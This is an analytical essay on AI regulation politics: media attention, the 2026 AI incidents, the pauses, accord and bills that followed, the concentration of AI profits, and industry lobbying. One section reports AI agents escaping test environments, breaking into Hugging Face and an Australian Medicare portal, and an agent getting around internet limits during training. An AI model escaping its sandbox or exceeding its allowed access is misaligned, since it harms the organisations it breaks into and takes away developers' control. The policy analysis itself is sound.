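Voters learn of most disasters through the press, which can also create a scandal by investigating a harm that nobody had noticed. Olson's citizen has no reason to study regulation, which the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. *Media versus Special Interests* (Dyck, Moss and Zingales, 2013) argued that profit-seeking media partly solve this problem by mixing news with entertainment. People buy a magazine for the stories and learn about railroads or food safety along the way. The paper tested the idea on the muckraking magazines of the early twentieth century, which exposed business and political abuses, and found that they affected how US representatives and senators voted on regulatory issues.

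A magazine's influence is hard to separate from the mood of its readers. A district of angry farmers might buy more copies and also elect a reformer, even if the articles persuaded no one. Publishers also have a commercial reason to choose abuses that make good stories, and a dispute over who may audit an AI model would probably sell fewer copies than a report on rotten meat.

Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2020), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, studied how unrelated major news events affected 425 House votes between 2005 and 2014. Such events draw public attention away from Congress, but legislators cannot control them and they have no direct bearing on a bill's merits. When the interests of a member's long-term donors conflicted with those of constituents, members were more likely to side with the donors, and this tendency was significantly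 stronger when other news distracted the public. The researchers found no sign that members timed sensitive votes to follow such events.

Balles and his co-authors studied ordinary votes, not the aftermath of disasters. But their result suggests that when a disaster makes lobbying harder for one industry, it may make lobbying easier for all the others, because legislators' dealings with them go unnoticed for a few weeks.

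### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an August report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had also escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

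The other main case was in Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI said it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The public learned of the incident in September.

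These events were alarming but did little visible damage, so they resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. They worried people mainly because the developers had not controlled their own systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", though a single poll can't show how much the incidents contributed. Some opponents have organized as Birkland's theory predicts. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

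### What followed by December 2026

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies decide when to end them | No |
| White House accord | First deadlines fall on December 31 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission investigation | Under way | It relies on existing law |
| US federal bills on frontier AI | None passed | Not yet |
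| Australian regulator and incident reporting | The government plans a bill in 2027 | Not yet |

The companies acted first. "Path to Astra" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts". On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a much broader pause, the Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". The pauses delayed the companies' work and probably reduced their revenue, so they were more than publicity, but each company chose how much to stop and when to resume.

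On September 29, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
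- An outside auditor checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also doesn't appear to cover the wider industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and said they would "aim" to have board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027.

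Voluntary agreements helped the tobacco industry head off binding rules, and the accord could do the same for AI companies. It improves on separate promises because the main rivals accept the same checks, but a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord relies instead on auditors that the companies choose and pay.

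The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has more power over the labs. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. Compelled documents badly damaged the cigarette companies, although the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case. Baker Botts links the agency's pressure to the recent breaches, but Axios reported in "FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety" that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident may not have caused it.

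### Bills in Congress

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them $20 million a day.

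Yet the bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The drafters of the 1938 drug law had several months after the deaths to add a rule that dealt with the cause. Sponsors who introduce a bill within days benefit from public attention but have less time to learn what happened. The kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, so its sponsors could correct it.

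The more developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June, so Congress already had a draft when the break-in became public.

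The sponsors have since disagreed about preemption, the same question that held up oil spill legislation for years. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding certain duties. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. A much harsher bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. On December 4 AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

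Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have influenced some senators as much as the hacking did. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill largely because of the resignation. This fits Wilson's view that politicians prefer an issue with a person at its center, since the hacking involved hundreds of software agents and no identifiable victim.

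The lack of a law by early December is weak evidence that the industry has blocked one. Only about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and of the three successful cases above, only the thalidomide law came faster. Some legislators are preparing for the next incident. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus in November that plans to have developers, outside experts and officials brief lawmakers together whenever a serious incident occurs. Democrats also won both houses of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections, though Trump can veto what they pass.

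### Australia's plan for mandatory reporting

Australia has gone further towards binding rules. Its parliament set up a bipartisan inquiry into AI in August, before the public knew of the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that in October the committee urged the government to place independent experts inside the leading labs. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and a duty on companies to report cyber incidents and misbehaving models. The inquiry gave the government a ready source of proposals when the scandal broke.

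OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Such a law would cost them little, like the laws that labs have backed most firmly in the United States. Australia also has no frontier lab, so the direct costs of regulation fall mostly on foreign companies, which its government has less reason to protect than the US government does.

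The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to a lab's systems. Regulators could not penalize companies using certain information the companies had to hand over about possible unauthorized activity, though they could investigate independently. That protection should make companies more willing to report honestly, but it would also weaken the threat of punishment.

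Mandatory reporting could also affect how often the public hears of such events. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for weeks before Australians did, and the labs acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone. If a regulator received prompt reports and published them, legislators would learn of failures soon after they happened, and companies would have less control over when a scandal began.

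## How concentrated the gains from advanced AI are

The blocking argument's first premise is that the gains from AI go to a few firms and their investors. "Gains" can mean profit, value or a stake. Value is everything people get from the technology, including benefits they don't pay for, and a stake is what someone would lose from a particular restriction. A lab can lose money this year, give its users far more value than they pay for, and still have its whole future depend on a vote on a training cap. Companies lobby to protect their stakes, which may be much larger than their current profits.

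### Where the profit goes

The chipmaker Nvidia has made by far the most money. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, its sales to data centers reached $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after the direct cost of the products.

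The frontier labs earn much less, and the two largest independent ones spent more than they earned in their latest quarter. The figures in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
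|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | To October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI's figures are the least certain because they come from press accounts of a presentation to investors. Those accounts put its loss for the previous quarter at $10.1 billion, whereas *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, had put it at $12.3 billion.

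Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was an accounting effect. The company had raised money by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the noteholders' gain as a loss. That charge came to about $94.3 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

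The two labs together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, about 25% of Nvidia's data center sales. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI services, but much of Nvidia's revenue probably comes from companies investing ahead of demand, with money from shareholders, lenders or older businesses. Nvidia's profit could shrink quickly if investors stopped expecting that spending to be profitable.

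Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter, or 56% of the total. Some of them gain from AI in several ways. Google and Microsoft rent computing to other companies and bundle AI models with it. Along with Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom, both also agreed to buy shares in Anthropic as part of a $26 billion private sale in November. Google's and Microsoft's AI profits are hard to isolate because they also earn large sums from advertising or office software.

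Software firms that build products on the labs' models pay the labs and increasingly compete with them. In October OpenAI released a cheap model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, and it has begun selling a version of ChatGPT for investment banking. A software company in one of those markets might benefit from a limit on the labs. Among business customers generally, a few large buyers matter most. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026). But the customer base is also broad, since more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses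 shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported.

### Measuring market concentration

The sum of squared market shares that described the cigarette market is called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the firms' percentage shares of a market, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is 1,000 for ten equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

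In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned 63% of the two labs' combined revenue and OpenAI 37%, which puts the index at 63² + 37², or about 5,300. This overstates concentration in the whole market because it leaves out every other developer. If Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI did, the shares would be about 46%, 27% and 27%, and the index would be about 3,600, still slightly above the cigarette market's 3,336 in 2005.

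Consumer chatbots look less concentrated when measured by users instead of money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 and found that 81.4% used ChatGPT, 55% used Google's Gemini, 18.7% used Anthropic's Claude and 16.4% used xAI's Grok. The average person used 2.6 products, and dividing by that number gives these four 31%, 21%, 7% and 6% of all use, with other products making up the remaining 34%. If none of those was more popular than Grok, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between about 1,500 and 1,700, which is as concentrated as a market of about six equal firms.

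Counting users probably makes the market look more competitive than it is, because someone who tries Grok once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. The leader also depends on the measure, with Anthropic first in revenue but third in use. By either measure, there are few enough firms for each to notice whether the others are paying for a joint lobby.

### How much innovators keep

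Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies introducing new technology in the American economy kept about 2.2% of its value between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his working paper. The rest reached customers, mainly through lower prices. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

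His figure combines two estimates. An innovator captures about 7% of the value in the first year, and then loses about 20% of that profit each year as patents expire, competitors copy the idea and better products appear. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year from now on. If a is the share captured at first, d the yearly rate at which the profit decays and r the interest rate for discounting future money, the innovator's share of the total value is roughly

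a × r/(r + d).

An interest rate of 9% reproduces his result, since 0.07 × 0.09/0.29 is about 0.022. The innovator ends up with much less than 7% because the profit fades while the value to society continues.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture 2.2% of the gains from innovation counts only profit above the normal return on investment. Shareholders who pay for a data center also earn that normal return, so the estimate understates what owners receive. It is also an average for the whole economy, and some innovators capture far more, especially in industries with strong patents such as pharmaceuticals.

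Investors can badly overestimate how much of the value they create innovators will keep. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in technology companies' share prices in the late 1990s, about $6 trillion, made sense only if the companies could keep around 90% of the value they created. His own estimates implied a rise of only $400 billion. AI investors may be making the same mistake, but companies lobby according to the profits they expect, so they may fund a lobbying campaign even if those expectations are wrong.

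### What consumers get

Economic statistics miss most of AI's benefits to ordinary users because most people use chatbots without paying. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate a demand curve and the average amount people would need. Someone who gives up a paid tool also saves the subscription fee, so the answers already account for what users pay.

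In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users aged 18 to 64. The researchers had estimated the total at $116 billion in July 2025, when the average was $98. Their latest estimate, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

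People value the tools unevenly. Half of the users in March would have given them up for $11.48 a month or less. That half can account for at most $5.74 of the $124.50 average, so the other half accounts for more than 95% of the total. About 12% of respondents would not have given them up even for $500. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, so the total may be too low, but it may instead be too high if people answering a hypothetical question in an online survey ask for more than they would accept.

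Avinash Collis, one of the researchers, had earlier used the $98 average to estimate that consumers gained $97 billion in 2024. American revenue from the same tools was about $7 billion, so he concluded that consumers had received 93% of the gains. He and Brynjolfsson presented the comparison in a newspaper article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes.

That proportion fits Nordhaus's finding that users get nearly all the gains, but the two calculations measure different things. Collis compared consumer surplus with revenue, which is a poor proxy for profit when developers are losing money. He also left out the chipmakers. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and four such quarters would exceed the entire estimated consumer surplus in the United States. This doesn't prove that Nvidia gets more than the public, because Nvidia sells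 worldwide and the American survey doesn't count what employers gain when their staff use AI. But the 93% covers only consumers and chatbot sellers in 2024, and nobody has a comparable figure for the entire industry in 2026.

### Who owns the companies

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and their expectations of AI changed sharply in late 2026. In the six weeks to late November, the seven largest American technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Two of the seven, Apple and Tesla, are only partly AI companies. Prices had partly recovered by December 1.

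| Company | Estimated value | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $3.44 trillion | November 20, share price |
| Nvidia | About $3.4 trillion | November 20, share price |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Early November, private funding round |
| Anthropic | Over $1 trillion | November 19, offer price of $83 a share |
| Anthropic | Roughly $1.4 trillion | December 1, share price of $110.76 |

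The values for Alphabet and Nvidia come from Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash*, and OpenAI's comes from Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The December 1 estimate for Anthropic is the share price in The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) multiplied by the number of shares that the company's filing implied. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that the price had dropped to $73.85 six days earlier, so investors raised their estimate of the company by half in that time.

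Tens of millions of people own shares in listed AI companies through index funds and pension funds. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, directly or through a fund or retirement account, but most of them owned little. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of households held nearly 90% of household-owned shares and mutual funds in 2025, and the richest 1% held about half. The poorer half of households held about 1%. The Federal Reserve figures leave out most workplace pensions, which are spread more widely.

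Suppose American households had owned all of the seven companies in these proportions when the companies' shares lost $4 trillion in value. The average household would have lost about $600 in the poorer half, about $9,000 in the next 40%, and about $1.5 million in the richest 1%. Foreign investors own some of the shares, so the real losses were smaller, but the proportions would be similar. Losing $9,000 from a retirement account is much easier to notice than losing a chatbot that the typical user would give up for about $11 a month.

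The free riding that Olson described does not stop a company from acting for its shareholders. A saver with a few hundred dollars in Nvidia never has to decide whether to pay for lobbying, because Nvidia's managers spend the company's money on behalf of all its owners. Control can be more concentrated than ownership. Anthropic's seven founders own a small part of it, but a special class of share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. People who own Anthropic through an index fund share in its profits but have almost no say in what it asks governments to do.

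The companies also own parts of one another. Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on October 25, including $65.5 billion in companies that are mostly private. When suppliers own shares in their customers, a cap on training reduces both their sales and the value of those shares. Chipmakers and labs therefore have more reason to oppose a cap together than lead additive makers and refiners had to stay united in the 1970s.

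### Whose stake is large enough to fight for

A hypothetical restriction on AI would cost ten firms and 200 million users a total of $100 billion a year. As in the first worked example, a $50 million campaign would cut the restriction's chances by 5 percentage points. The table shows each party's stake under different divisions of the loss between firms and users.

| Firms' share of the loss | Loss per firm | Loss per user | One firm's expected gain from the campaign |
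|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $490 | $10 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $450 | $50 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $250 | $250 million |

The firms' stake depends heavily on how the loss is split, and the users' stake much less so. When the firms bear half the loss, any one of them would gain by paying for the campaign alone, and at 10% each would just break even. At Nordhaus's figure of about 2%, no firm would pay alone to avoid a single year's loss, but the ten could share the cost and together gain $100 million. If the restriction lasted more than five years, any one of them would again gain by paying alone. Even in the first row, each firm would lose about 400,000 times as much as a user.

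The labs have more at stake than their current profits suggest, because they have promised to spend heavily. By September 30, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. At the latest quarter's pace, a year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, so a rule that froze revenue at that level would leave Anthropic unable to meet those payments from sales alone. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and it says it would lose to rivals if that failed. Restricting such work would threaten that plan.

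Anthropic would not collapse immediately. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash before the company's public share sale, and the company expected the sale to raise another $84.6 billion. The total would cover three times the next year's commitments. OpenAI has less room, since 张 put its fixed computing commitments through 2030 at about $665 billion and its losses are much larger than Anthropic's.

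Technology stocks fell sharply on November 5, 2026, partly because investors expected a slower build-out of data centers to cost them. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was on track to lose more than $2 trillion that day, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Two days earlier, voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centers and Democrats had won the midterm elections, as Oreskovic wrote in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new data center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. Investors were also worried about debt and the returns on AI spending, so $2 trillion is too high an estimate of what regulation would cost them.

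Consumers probably receive a large part of AI's value, but this matters little for the blocking argument because the leading labs and Nvidia each have a great deal to lose, which satisfies the weaker version of its premise. Their users could add votes to the firms' money or stay out of the dispute.

### Whether users would defend the technology

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI says they are 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. In the United States, the 12% of users who refused $500 a month in the March survey would be about 14 million adults. A group that large could decide a close election if its members voted on the issue. Users also aren't especially worried about AI's effect on jobs, since only one in five in the survey thought job automation at least somewhat likely. Politicians may leave AI alone because they fear such voters, even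 if nobody organizes them.

But the survey asked about losing every AI tool, and few proposals would take them all away. A cap on training would leave existing models in place and prevent only later improvements. The rise in average value from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026 gives a rough idea of what such improvements are worth to consumers. If better models caused the whole increase, a freeze in July 2025 would have cost the average user $26.50 a month by the following March. For 115 million users, that is about $37 billion a year, or a fifth of the consumer surplus. Value per user then fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though new models came out. The estimate also ignores any slowdown in user growth that a freeze might have caused.

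Users would lose even less from a rule that stopped only one company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the values that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude placed on AI, and using several tools made no significant difference either. They suggested that the average user can easily substitute one tool for another. If a regulator refused a licence to one lab, the lab would lose its business, but its customers could move to a competitor.

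The midterm votes are the best recent evidence of how AI users vote, and they went against the industry. More than half of working-age Americans use generative AI, but many local measures to restrict data centers passed. These results suggest that people who use AI feel no general loyalty to the industry that provides it. They don't show whether users would defend the chatbots themselves, since people can oppose a noisy building near their home and keep using a chatbot that runs in another state. The votes therefore don't fully support the conclusion of Steve Sostick, a market analyst quoted by The Standard, that American voters "are not fans of artificial intelligence." Users might vote with the labs against a ban on existing tools, but the labs would probably have to fight a limit on unreleased models mostly by themselves.

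### How competition and open models could change the split

Competition tends to move gains from the labs to their customers. Suppose a task is worth $15 to a customer, who pays a lab $10 for it, and the lab spends $6 on computing. The customer gains $5 and the lab $4. If a rival then offers an equally good service for $7, the lab has to match the price. The customer's gain rises to $8 and the lab's falls to $1, but the supplier of computing still collects $6. Lower prices may also lead customers to buy more tasks, which would increase chip sales.

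Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make such competition more likely because a company can offer the service without training its own model. 张 named the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek among the pressures that led OpenAI to cut the price of one model by 20% and another by 80% in late July. OpenAI's gross margin had already fallen from 42% in 2025 to 39% in the first quarter of 2026.

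Some companies that release AI models earn their money elsewhere. On December 1 Amazon introduced an open-weight model called Ergo and Nvidia introduced several models, including Nemotron 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Cheap models bring Amazon more customers for its computing services and Nvidia more buyers for its chips, so both can profit from models that push down the labs' prices. Amazon also released a new AI chip that day. If hyperscalers replaced some of Nvidia's chips with their own, part of Nvidia's profit would move to them, and the public would gain only if the hyperscalers passed on the savings.

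Nordhaus's formula shows how much faster copying could reduce the share of a new model's value that labs keep. Suppose the labs initially capture 20% of the value. If that profit decays by 20% a year, they keep about 6% of the total value. If competitors copy each advance so quickly that the profit decays by 60% a year, the labs keep less than 3%. A lab can respond by releasing new models more often, so a cap on training directly threatens its income.

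In the illustrative table, if competition cut the firms' share of the loss from 10% to 2%, no firm would be willing to pay for a one-year campaign alone. The ten firms would then need to agree on how to split the bill, as the cigarette companies did when they funded the Tobacco Institute in proportion to their sales.

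## Whether AI's beneficiaries have blocked restriction so far

The leading labs and Nvidia have enough at stake to pay for a long campaign against regulation, but that does not show such campaigns succeed. The blocking argument's third premise is that organized, well-funded interests usually stop or weaken restrictions. Since 2024 the AI industry has fought over rules in state capitals, Congress, the European Union and small towns. The outcomes are more direct evidence on this premise than the history of tobacco or lead.

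| Dispute | What most of the industry wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A veto | The governor vetoed it and signed a milder law a year later |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Passage | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A veto or weaker terms | The governor signed it with weaker terms |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026 | Repeal or weaker terms | The state replaced it with a weaker law |
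| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | A veto | The governor signed it |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Delay | The EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
| US federal law on frontier models | Light duties that override state laws | Congress had passed nothing by early December 2026 |

These are prominent disputes, not a random sample, so the number of wins means little. Still, the companies usually got a later or milder rule, and they did worst when they needed Congress to pass a bill.

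### Laws that became milder or later

California nearly enacted a strict law on advanced AI in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included AI safety groups, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

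Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Nobody can tell how much the lobbying influenced him, but the companies had to persuade only one official after losing in the legislature. SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later, did not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

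New York also weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version Assemblyman Alex Bores got through the legislature would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025. The final law drops the ban on release, closely follows California's SB 53 and caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models".

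The European Union has delayed part of its 2024 AI Act. Rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". In 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. But the bodies writing the technical standards companies need to comply had also fallen behind, so officials had a practical reason to wait. The delay didn't affect the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and matter more to frontier labs.

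### The attempt to override state laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count includes strict and trivial laws alike, but it shows how many separate fights a company faces without a national rule. Using its own assumptions, the group estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

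In 2025 supporters of preemption put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The industry was trying to change the law, which Baumgartner's lobbying study found much harder than defending existing policy. Its opponents also had a concentrated interest of their own, because governors, attorneys general and state legislators in both parties would have lost powers they were already using.

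President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that a president cannot cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

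The threat of a lawsuit can work even if Butler is right. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Butler's group said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group had asked him to veto it.

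The industry's supporters in Congress have since asked for less. In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal cut the ban on state laws to three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the ban to state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan later began rewriting it to protect stricter state laws. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected even to the three-year ban, saying at a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia withdrew his own AI safety bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it.

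Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in July that the companies had clearly lost the fight over state laws. She added that little else about regulation had changed, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Financial Times report. Kak thought lobbying explained why the federal government preferred informal signals to enforceable rules. The administration's dislike of regulation is another likely cause.

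### Who lobbies on AI

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted lobbyists working on AI and related issues by searching federal disclosure forms for mentions of AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026, *Generative Influence*).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI at least once | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
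| People who lobbied on data centers | 68 | 406 |
| Organizations lobbying on AI | 304 | 1,024 |

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist hiring in 2025, counting a lobbyist once for each client. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the other 18%.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their counts can't show that. They count a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else, and the forms don't record which side anyone took. Most of the corporate lobbying came from outside the software industry, including from hospitals, retailers and media companies. News Corp and Netflix own material that AI developers would like to use, so they may want some limits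 on developers. The search also misses some activity, such as lobbying on data centers that a company reported as "energy infrastructure".

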